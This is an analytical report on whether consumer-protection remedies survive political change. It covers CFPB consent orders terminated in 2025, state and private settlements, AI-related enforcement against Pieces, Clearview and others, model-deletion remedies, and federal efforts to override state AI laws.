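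The same article reported that the credit union had also escaped the $15 million fine, which is probably wrong, because the fine had come due more than seven months earlier and the order barred the return of any money already paid. In the Office of Sen. Gallego's *Letter to CFPB re Reversal of Navy Federal Credit Union Consent Order* (2025), a group of senators asked Vought how much of the fine and the refunds Navy Federal had paid. Military Times' *Senators criticize CFPB for dropping action on troops overdraft fees* (2025) reported that neither the credit union nor the agency would answer the question about refunds.

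Two other orders suggest that the refunds were lost because of how and when they were to be paid. On the same day, Vought ended an order against Fay Servicing, a mortgage company. Fay had already paid the CFPB the $3 million it owed borrowers, and the agency said it would still distribute the money, Banking Dive reported. In 2022, Regions Bank settled over the same kind of overdraft fee and agreed to refund at least $141 million. It issued payments under its refund plan before the CFPB ended its order. When Trump took office, Regions' order was almost 28 months old and Navy Federal's was 74 days old.

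Starting refunds early does not always protect them from cancellation. In November 2023, the CFPB ordered Toyota to return $48 million to customers over claims that it had tricked them into buying extra products with their car loans. Eighteen months later, Toyota had still not finished paying. The agency then cancelled about $42 million of the refunds without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Lets Toyota Escape Over $40 Million in Customer Refunds* (2025). Because the CFPB had lifted the duty to pay, Toyota could keep that money without violating the order.

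Consumer Federation of America's *Payments to Consumers At Risk Memo* (July 2025) estimated that the CFPB had cancelled more than $120 million in refunds and penalties from three settlements. The three are probably Toyota, Navy Federal and Wise, though their amounts match the total only if Navy Federal had refunded almost nothing by then. The memo's larger figure of $360 million also includes money that companies might still pay. *CFPB Year in Review Report*, by Senate Banking Committee staff, estimated the loss from abandoned settlements at $225 million.

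### Wise's smaller penalty

On January 30, 2025, the CFPB ordered Wise, which sends money abroad for more than three million US customers, to refund about $450,000 to customers it had misled about fees and to pay a $2.025 million penalty. On May 15, the agency replaced that order with one that kept the refunds but cut the penalty to $44,955, about a tenth of the refunds.

The CFPB explained its decision on Wise, unlike its decisions on Toyota and Navy Federal. It cited the part of its statute that governs the size of penalties, its past treatment of similar conduct and cooperation, an executive order on deregulation, and its own withdrawal of guidance on deceptive advertising by money transfer firms. It is reasonable to consider cooperation and past cases, since companies that cooperate usually pay less and an agency ought to treat similar cases alike. But the CFPB didn't show in its announcement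 how any of these points leads to a 98% cut, and the guidance it withdrew had only interpreted a statutory ban on deception that was still in force.

Wise agreed to the amended order, so it is a new settlement on easier terms. In the *Amended Consent Order*, the CFPB "asserts" violations of law, whereas it "identified" them in its 2023 order against Toyota. The milder verb may make the order slightly less useful to others who want to cite it.

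### Citibank and Regions

In November 2023, the CFPB issued an order against Citibank after finding that the bank gave extra scrutiny to credit card applicants it took to be Armenian American, and often rejected them, because their surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan". Trainers told employees not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. The bank paid the penalty and refunds, and in October 2025 the agency ended the order three years early.

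In April 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and other lawmakers asked the CFPB to explain the termination in *Letter to CFPB on Citi Discrimination* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). Vought's reply, which Banking Dive obtained, is the fullest defense of any of these terminations. He called the discrimination the "rogue conduct" of a few underwriters at one location, and the order "outrageous overreach". Citibank had fired the employees in 2020 and retrained its other underwriters. He wrote that the bank had no unfulfilled obligations and had promised to keep monitoring itself.

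His best point is that Citibank had acted before the CFPB ordered it to do anything. But the claim about unfulfilled obligations can only mean that the bank was up to date, since the order still had three years to run. The CFPB can also no longer enforce the bank's promise to monitor itself. He also complained that the bank had sent refunds to people who were not Armenian, with names such as Christian and Bryan, and said they had not been affected. They might have been, because both names have the endings that employees were allegedly looking for.

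The agency ended Regions' order after 34 months, even though the order had no expiry date. An order without an expiry date lasts longer than a fixed-term order only if officials keep it in place.

### Money paid early

At least eight of the companies had paid their penalties before the CFPB ended their orders: the six in the table from Fay to Draper & Kramer, plus Bank of America and the credit union VyStar. Together they paid $131.5 million, and there is no sign that the agency returned any of it. The CFPB mostly cited the payments as its reason for ending the orders. For example, it told U.S. Bank and Apple that they had met certain obligations, then waived the rest.

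The refunds fared worse because they took longer to pay, and the continuing duties fared worst. The CFPB terminated 17 administrative orders, and each termination ended the company's remaining duties. Early payment therefore does not protect the later parts of an order, and it may even make them easier to drop.

VyStar falls in between. Before the CFPB terminated its order early, the credit union had paid its $1.5 million penalty and checked that members who asked for refunds got them. According to Mondaq's *CFPB terminates consent order against credit union early*, the agency left open what would happen to eligible members who had not asked.

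The FTC's model deletion clauses are more like the penalties than Navy Federal's refunds. Everalbum had to delete its models within 90 days, whether or not the agency had approved its method. Requiring a company to submit a deletion plan and wait for approval would allow new officials to let it keep the model by not responding, even though the requirement might seem more careful.

### A decree that the agency promised to ignore

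The CFPB accused the mortgage lender Draper & Kramer of redlining in Chicago and Boston. The agency filed the case with a settlement on January 17, 2025, and a federal judge in Illinois signed the decree a week later, four days after Trump took office. The company, which had stopped making mortgage loans in 2024, paid $1.5 million and accepted a five-year ban from the mortgage business and a permanent ban on discriminating in lending.

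The CFPB sent its no-action letter 111 days later. According to the CFPB's *Draper & Kramer Mortgage Corporation* case page, it gave three grounds:

- The company had paid the penalty and left the business, so monitoring the decree would waste resources.
- Under an executive order on equal opportunity, the agency now concentrates on lending cases with direct evidence of overt racial discrimination and identified victims, and this case had neither.
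- The agency wants to spend its effort on pressing threats to consumers, especially service members and veterans.

It therefore promised to stop monitoring the company and to "take no steps to enforce" the decree, without asking the judge for anything. Another judge in the same court was then considering the CFPB's request to undo the Townstone settlement, and he refused it four weeks later. A letter avoids the risk of refusal because no court has to rule on it.

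The first ground is enough to justify this letter, because a lender that no longer lends doesn't need monitoring. The other two would apply equally to a bank that was still open and still avoiding Black neighborhoods, so a similar letter could do far more harm in another case.

#### Who else could enforce it

The decree makes its terms "enforceable by the Bureau" (the CFPB). The judge also kept the power to enforce the decree, but the company reports to the CFPB, not the court, so the judge would probably never learn of a breach.

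Borrowers can't easily take the agency's place. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court wrote that people who are not parties to a consent decree cannot enforce it, even if the parties meant it to benefit them. If someone told the judge about a willful breach, the judge could open a criminal contempt case and appoint a private lawyer to prosecute if the government declined, but judges rarely do this. Other agencies and private plaintiffs can bring new cases under the law over the same lending, but those cases would not enforce the decree.

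#### Whether a later administration could revive it

Nothing in the letter changes the decree, so a new director could withdraw the letter and start enforcing again. But under the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), every term except the permanent ban on discrimination ends on January 24, 2030, five years after the judge signed the order. The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, which leaves just over a year to enforce those terms.

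That year could matter more than it seems because the CFPB can still extend the decree. If it files an action alleging a violation before the five years are up, the decree runs for another five years from that filing, unless a court finds that there was no violation. A new director would therefore want to review the company's conduct quickly.

Punishing violations committed while the letter was in force would be harder. Courts seldom hold the government to an official's earlier promise, but the judge sets the size of any penalty, and few judges would be severe with a company that had relied on a written assurance. A revived decree would therefore mostly govern future conduct. The evidence of past violations would also be weaker. The company must keep its compliance records for as long as the decree lasts, but if nobody asks to see them for four years, the agency won't know whether the company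 has kept them.

### Ignoring an order without saying so

An agency can stop enforcing its orders without changing them, for example by no longer reading compliance reports. The CFPB's statute lets the agency decide whether to ask a court to enforce an administrative order, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* courts presume that they can't review such decisions.

Nobody can count the orders that an agency silently stops enforcing, and the CFPB's count of 22 leaves them out. Vought has tried to cut the CFPB's staff by about 90%, and an agency of that size could not check much of what the remaining orders require. A company whose order is neglected has less assurance than Draper & Kramer, because it has no promise to show the next director. It may therefore keep complying, so silent neglect probably does less harm than a public letter.

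### What a new administration would have to do

An agency can decide to start enforcing an unenforced order again, but if it has terminated the order, it needs a new case, which the company has strong reason to fight.

The main obstacle is the deadline for suing. Under its own statute, the CFPB must sue within three years of discovering a violation. It knew about Navy Federal's fees by November 7, 2024, at the latest, so that deadline falls no later than November 2027, more than a year before the next president takes office. The deadline for Toyota passed last month, if not earlier. The law allows exceptions, such as when a company agrees to suspend the deadline, but neither company has any reason to agree now.

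Navy Federal's second defense is that the CFPB, in the 2024 order, released it from liability for the past practices the agency knew about. The credit union would say that this release survived the termination. A new director could answer that Vought ended the whole order, and that a company shouldn't keep the benefits of a bargain after escaping its obligations. I think either argument could win, and no court seems to have decided the question.

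A new director might try to revive a terminated consent order by rescinding the termination, since the statute lets the agency set aside its own orders. The company would reply that it consented only to the original order. Without the company's consent, the CFPB must serve a notice of charges and hold a hearing, which amounts to a new case.

New misconduct is easier to pursue. If Navy Federal charged the same fees again, each charge would be a new violation with its own three-year deadline for suing. But the agency would have to prove that the fees are unlawful, whereas under the old order it only had to prove that the credit union had charged them.

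An administration that wants a lasting change gets much more from terminating an order than from issuing a no-action letter. But an agency can use a no-action letter to stop enforcing a court decree without a judge's permission.

### The CFPB's defense and the critics' reply

The CFPB attributes its 2025 record to its priorities. It says it is focusing on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, avoiding novel legal theories, and leaving alone what other federal or state regulators already cover. It closed about 40% of its pending investigations on this basis. In a May 2025 notice withdrawing guidance, it pointed out that state attorneys general can enforce the federal consumer finance law themselves.

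Limited resources are a fair reason to end some of these orders, since monitoring companies over old or corrected problems is a poor use of staff time. One of the two orders against Washington Federal dated from 2013 and concerned mistakes in mortgage data from 2011. The order against Planet Home Lending was more than eight years old, and Orrick (2025) notes that the lender had paid its $265,000 in refunds and changed its practices.

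The same reason hardly applies to Navy Federal, because the credit union would have calculated and sent the refunds itself, and the CFPB mainly had to review a plan. The case also fits the agency's stated priorities almost perfectly. It had identifiable victims and a known loss, and the credit union mainly serves troops, veterans and their families.

The objection to novel theories explains why the CFPB ended Synchrony Bank's 2014 order, which the agency said relied partly on disparate impact. The objection is less convincing for overdraft fees, because federal bank regulators had warned about deceptive charges of this kind in 2015 and Regions had already settled over them, although a settlement doesn't prove the theory is right.

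U.S. Bank's case did involve duplication, because another federal regulator had separately fined the bank $15 million. States can also continue enforcement without the CFPB, as New York did in two lawsuits that the agency left.

Critics mainly object that the CFPB usually acted without public explanation. Consumer Federation of America made this complaint in *Trump's CFPB Has Let More Than 40 Lawbreakers Off the Hook* (2025), and warned that financial firms could now escape punishment by waiting for new leadership. In the same press release, Mike Pierce, who runs Protect Borrowers, raised the possibility of backroom deals. The release offered no direct evidence of any, only the lack of reasons and the involvement of at least four of the companies in mergers or product deals that year. The CFPB could easily have answered the critics by publishing its reasons and the amount each company still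 owed.

The warning about waiting applies to refunds and compliance duties, but mostly not to penalties due in ten days. A company that wanted to exploit a change of leadership would pay the fine promptly and delay the refund plan. The CFPB's argument about duplication doesn't help customers who are still owed refunds. No state was a party to Navy Federal's order, so a state that wanted the refunds paid would have to build its own case.

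## States, private plaintiffs and foreign regulators

A federal agency that drops a case gives up only its own claims. Any separate order or agreement that a state, private plaintiff or foreign regulator has with the same company stays in force. It may still be weaker than it looks, because these parties often settle for less, rely on the federal agency to check compliance, or lose interest themselves.

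### What the states kept after Trident's federal decree ended

When the federal redlining case against Trident Mortgage settled in July 2022, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware each signed a parallel settlement with the company. Each was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a promise to an attorney general that ends an investigation without a lawsuit. Trident and its real estate affiliate, Fox & Roach, denied wrongdoing.

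The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* took effect on September 14, 2022, when the judge signed the federal decree. It runs for five years or until 90 days after the companies submit a report that satisfies the state, whichever is later. No provision ends the agreement if the federal decree ends early. The parties can extend deadlines themselves, but any other change needs a court's approval. The federal decree ended on June 2, 2025, so New Jersey's agreement should outlast it by at least 27 months.

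The state can enforce much less than that suggests. Most of the duties in the agreement come from the federal decree, including the $18.4 million loan fund, the advertising, the staff training and the four branches. The states have only "a consultative role" on those duties, and the federal agencies' decisions control. New Jersey can act alone only on matters that appear solely in the state agreements.

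Those remedies are modest. Fox & Roach had to set up a $150,000 marketing fund, shared among the three states, and send its agents on a diversity course. The companies also had to give the states separate compliance plans and reports.

It is unclear what happened to the shared duties when the decree ended. Trident could argue that the federal agencies had decided it was substantially in compliance, and that their decision binds New Jersey. The state could answer that it wrote the duties into its own agreement, which is now the only place they appear. Trident probably has the better argument, because the agreement sorts the duties by comparing them with the decree as it stood in 2022. No court seems to have ruled on this, and there may be little reason to ask one now that the loan fund is spent. A state could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that lets it enforce every shared duty if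 the federal order ends early.

Other parts of the agreement are better designed. The state doesn't waive a term by failing to enforce it, so a later attorney general can resume enforcement. The state must give the companies 45 days to fix a breach before going to state court. Trident's parent company, HomeServices of America, guaranteed the obligations, which is useful because Trident had stopped lending. Delaware got the same guarantee and a five-year term, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings Announces Major Settlement With Former Top Mortgage Lender*.

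In exchange for these terms, New Jersey released its claims over the past conduct. It also waived a penalty because Trident was paying one to the CFPB. If the agreement fails, the state can't return to its original case.

### When the CFPB left and New York stayed

A state that sues alongside a federal agency is in a stronger position because it already has its own claims before the judge. A state attorney general who sues under the federal consumer finance law must notify the CFPB, which may join the case but can't veto it.

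New York and the CFPB sued the money transfer company MoneyGram in April 2022 over late transfers and mishandled complaints. The complaint was amended on January 24, 2025, four days after Trump took office, and the CFPB asked to withdraw ten weeks later, according to the CFPB's *MoneyGram International, Inc. and MoneyGram Payment Systems, Inc*. New York continued the case alone. In June 2025 MoneyGram agreed to pay $250,000 and accept three years of compliance monitoring, Payments Dive reported. The company called the case a legacy matter that involved no harm to consumers.

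Goodwin's *NY Attorney General Announces $250,000 Settlement with Money Transfer Provider* (2025) shows that New York's claims rested partly on the federal statute, so the state was enforcing federal law after the CFPB had left. A judge entered the settlement as a final judgment, and the CFPB has no role in it to give up. But $250,000 is small for a company that handles about $200 billion in transfers a year.

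New York and the CFPB sued Credit Acceptance, a large lender to car buyers with poor credit, in January 2023, accusing it of making loans that it predicted borrowers could not repay. The CFPB withdrew in April 2025, which limited the case to New York consumers, according to American Banker's *CFPB drops suit against auto lender Credit Acceptance*.

Other states then made enforcement national again. On September 17, 2026, Credit Acceptance settled with 40 states and Washington, D.C., for about $710 million, in a deal that also resolved New York's lawsuit. The total includes $634 million in forgiven debt, $60 million in restitution and a $15.5 million penalty, according to Claims Journal's *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026). The company denied wrongdoing.

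The headline figure overstates what the company lost. Nearly nine-tenths of it is debt that Credit Acceptance will stop trying to collect from borrowers it had often expected to default. The relief still helps those borrowers, because more than 55,000 people no longer owe the money and those whose cars had not been repossessed can keep them.

The settlement is also hard to undo. It took effect on November 2, 2026. For five years the company must forgive 95% of the debt on certain risky loans that fail quickly, and for seven years it must cap car prices for some buyers at 109% of book value, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026). The coalition included Alabama, Arkansas, Florida and Louisiana as well as California and Illinois, so one election is unlikely to change every member's position.

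Only two of the dropped CFPB lawsuits listed by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund had a state as co-plaintiff. At least two of the ten CFPB cases that the groups believed were still active have state partners, including one that seven attorneys general joined. If the agency left one of those cases, the states could continue without it.

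A state that wasn't part of the case has to file its own. In 2025, New York sued Capital One and the company behind the payment service Zelle after the CFPB dropped its lawsuits against both.

### State settlements over AI

The best-known state settlement with an AI company, which Texas reached with Pieces Technologies in September 2024, includes a way to end it. Pieces makes software that summarizes patients' records for hospitals, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied this.

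The company paid nothing. For five years, it must tell customers about known risks and limitations, and either explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises or have an independent auditor assess its products.

Pieces may ask for changes at any time and may ask Texas to rescind the whole agreement after one year. The one-year mark passed in 2025. Pieces can base a rescission request on its compliance record, new technology or industry standards, or changes in state or federal regulation, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement*. Pieces said in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* that a five-year limit "is not the norm".

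On paper, the Texas agreement is therefore easier to end than the FTC's order against Rytr, because ending that order required a finding about the public interest. But an exit clause can also help a state by persuading a small company to accept detailed duties. It also lets the state drop accuracy rules written for the AI of 2024, which may soon be useless. A better clause would require the company to publish its request to end the agreement and show evidence of compliance.

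Massachusetts used its ordinary consumer protection and lending laws against the student lender Earnest in July 2025. The state alleged that Earnest's AI underwriting models could disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants. The company paid $2.5 million and agreed to test its models for unfair results.

Counts of state AI actions overstate how common such settlements are. The law firm Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) counted nine state AI actions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026. Seven of those 12 were guidance or similar announcements, and another was a letter to Congress. Companies can't breach guidance or a letter as they could a settlement, but both show what attorneys general might sue over next. Coalitions of 57, 42 and 36 states and territories have also formed around AI.

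State AI laws add duties that don't depend on a settlement. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents of critical harm within 72 hours, according to Orrick (2026).

#### Whether states order model deletion

No state appears to have obtained an order to delete a trained model, although Lee notes that attorneys general and private plaintiffs have begun asking courts for one. Many state consumer laws let judges grant injunctions, so judges probably have the power to order deletion, but that power is as untested as the FTC's.

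California has come closest by statute. Since January 2025, its privacy law has covered personal information in AI systems that can output it. Californians can ask a company to delete personal information it collected from them, so a person could argue that this right covers a model that reveals their data. The company would probably try to filter the output or retrain part of the model before deleting the whole model.

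In the August 2026 settlement with nearly every state, Meta agreed to develop a model for detecting users under 13, which requires data about children. In return, the attorneys general released their child-privacy claims over that data, and Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on the release, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*. The trade is reasonable if the model keeps children off services meant for adults, but those states can't later use the released claims to seek the model's deletion. The release does not bind the FTC, which enforces the federal children's privacy law and could still object.

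### Private plaintiffs and Clearview AI

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from websites and social networks to build a facial recognition service for the police. An Illinois law lets people sue for $1,000 or $5,000 in damages over the unauthorized collection of their biometric data. Two private cases against Clearview under that law ended in very different remedies.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in an Illinois state court and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most private businesses nationwide access to its face database. It also bars sales to Illinois police and other state and local agencies until 2027. Clearview didn't have to delete its recognition model, and it could still license the software, without the database, to companies. No federal official had a role in the settlement, so a change of president did not affect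 it.

The other case combined class actions in a federal court in Chicago. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. Attorneys general from 22 states and Washington, D.C., objected, partly because the deal did not restrict Clearview's business. The judge approved the settlement in March 2025.

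The people whose faces Clearview copied now benefit financially if the company succeeds, so a deletion order would reduce the value of their settlement. The lawyers had a defensible reason for the deal, because a judgment that bankrupted the company might have paid the class nothing. Still, the deal shows the weakness of relying on private plaintiffs to protect the public. They can give up any remedy in exchange for money. An individual plaintiff usually needs no court approval to settle. In a class action, a judge must find the settlement fair to class members, but other people affected by the product have little say.

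Private plaintiffs can't sign away the government's claims, so the objecting states remained free to sue Clearview themselves, as Vermont had already done.

### Destruction under copyright law

Copyright owners, unlike the FTC, can rely on a statute that expressly mentions destruction. Under 17 U.S.C. 503, a court may impound infringing copies during a lawsuit. In its final judgment, it may order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of those copies and of the articles used to reproduce them, including plates, molds and film negatives. The court can decline to issue that order even if the owner wins.

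A copyright owner who wants a model destroyed must show that the developer infringed and that the model counts as a copy or as an article for making copies. Many developers argue that training is fair use, which copyright law permits. The second requirement is easier to meet if the model can reproduce long passages of the work. *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models on this basis in December 2023.

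Within one week in November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether AI models contain copies of their training data. The High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photos used to train it. A court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they had memorized. The rulings differ partly because the Munich court had evidence of outputs that closely matched the lyrics.

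The largest copyright settlement with an AI company did not require the company to destroy any models. Authors had sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries.

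That result follows from the ruling, because if only the library was unlawful, Section 503 gave the authors little basis for demanding the models. The authors also released their claims over Anthropic's past training on those works, but they kept claims about the models' outputs and did not license future training. An FTC-style clause covering anything derived "in whole or in part" from the pirated files would have gone much further, and any company would be reluctant to agree to it.

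Like the FTC's deletion duties, the duty to destroy the files is durable because the company has to do it once and soon. A later administration has no power over the settlement. But the settlement did not change the models, and an author who wants a model deleted would have to opt out of such a settlement and win a separate case.

### Foreign orders against Clearview and others

Foreign regulators have ordered Clearview to delete data more often than anyone in the United States has. Political changes in Washington cannot cancel these orders, but Clearview has resisted most of the orders.

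| Regulator | What it ordered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Australia (2021) | Stop collecting Australians' images and destroy those it had within 90 days | A tribunal largely upheld the findings in 2023; the regulator stopped pursuing the case in 2024 |
| British Columbia (2021) | Stop collecting images of people in the province and delete those it had | Clearview sued; a court upheld the order in December 2024 |
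| United Kingdom (2022) | Pay £7.5 million and delete UK residents' data | A tribunal overturned the order in 2023; a higher tribunal revived the case in October 2025 |
| France (2022) | Pay €20 million, stop collecting and delete within two months | The regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it complied |
| Netherlands (2024) | Pay €30.5 million and end the violations, or pay up to €5.1 million more | Clearview called the decision unlawful and unenforceable |

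Clearview's main argument is that it has no offices or customers in the countries that fined it. This is a weak defense of gathering the photos, since they showed those countries' residents, but Clearview's lack of a local presence explains why the fines are hard to collect. A European regulator has no local Clearview bank account to seize, so it would have to ask an American court for help, and American courts usually won't enforce another country's penalties.

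Clearview has also argued that it can't tell which faces belong to people in a particular place. This is difficult, because a photo on the web often carries no location. But in 2020 the company told a court in Illinois that it was blocking photos that showed signs of coming from the state. A regulator could order a similar filter, which would be imperfect but better than none.

Australia's case is the closest foreign parallel to the CFPB's silent neglect. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner announced that further action against Clearview was not warranted, partly because regulators elsewhere were already pursuing the company. The order stayed in place, but the regulator no longer planned to check whether Clearview had complied.

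A foreign regulator has much more power over a company that does business in its country. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that Kakao Pay, a payment app, had sent data on about 40 million users to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored customers for Apple. The regulator fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. Kakao Pay and Apple had Korean customers to lose, so they could hardly ignore the regulator the way Clearview had ignored European regulators.

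Similarly, the European Union's joint board of privacy regulators advised in December 2024 that a national regulator may order a company to erase an AI model built on unlawfully processed data if lesser measures are not enough. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue. For a large AI developer with many European customers, an erasure order might be the most durable remedy.

American politics can still affect foreign remedies indirectly. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules and fines he considered unfair to American companies. That August, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson warned technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy foreign governments might violate the FTC Act.

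### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The administration has made a similar argument against the states. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered obstacles to a national policy. He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. He also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs.

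An executive order can't cancel a state law or settlement by itself. Only Congress can override state law, directly or through the authority it gives an agency, and the courts decide whether it has. The Justice Department would therefore have to win in court, case by case.

The FTC responded in July 2026, more than three months late, by proposing a policy statement. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, companies risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's, which was aimed at AI systems that discriminate.

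The legal theory doesn't cover a company that openly explains why it adjusted its model, because that company isn't misleading anyone. A policy statement also doesn't bind the courts, and the FTC Act contains no clause that generally overrides state consumer law. The statement could still affect settlements. If a settlement with a state requires a company to correct a biased model, the company would have to weigh breaching the settlement against risking an FTC investigation, and it might use the conflict to ask the state for easier terms.

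Congress considered broader bans twice in 2025. The House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Lawmakers then tried and failed to add similar language to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general opposed the first attempt and 36 opposed the second, according to Kelley Drye (2025). The later FTC statement suggests that Colorado-style laws were still a problem for the administration in July 2026, so Congress had probably not overridden them by then.

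State legislators mostly kept pursuing AI legislation after the executive order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and by the spring of 2026 lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Troutman.

If Congress did act, a remedy's durability would depend heavily on the type of law behind it. The ban the House passed would have stopped states from *enforcing* AI laws, so it could have suspended existing orders under laws like Colorado's as well as preventing new cases. It exempted laws that treat AI like everything else. Texas based its case against Pieces on a general law against deceptive trade practices, which would probably have survived. Pieces could still have asked Texas to rescind the agreement, because the agreement's exit clause includes a change in federal regulation as a ground for doing so.

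An attorney general who wants an AI settlement to last should rely on general consumer protection law where the facts allow it, and should not make a change in federal policy grounds for ending the settlement.

### State officials change priorities too

Most state attorneys general are elected, and many use the office to run for governor or the Senate. In one week of July 2025, Massachusetts's attorney general settled with Earnest over possible bias against minority borrowers, and Missouri's Republican attorney general demanded information from four technology companies about whether they had trained chatbots to distort history. Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* places the two at very different ends of the political spectrum. Neither would be likely to spend much effort on the other's case if they swapped jobs.

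Several of these settlements already face turnover in the offices that enforce them. Josh Shapiro, who called Trident's conduct "systemic racism" as Pennsylvania's attorney general, is now the state's governor, and a Republican holds his old office. Paxton ran for the U.S. Senate in 2026 instead of seeking another term, so from January 2027 a new attorney general will decide whether to check Pieces' compliance.

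An assurance like New Jersey's can be easier to neglect than a judgment, because no judge oversees it and usually nobody outside the attorney general's office can demand the compliance reports. Under a multistate agreement like Credit Acceptance's, oversight would end only if dozens of attorneys general all stopped monitoring the company, although each may assume that another state is doing so.
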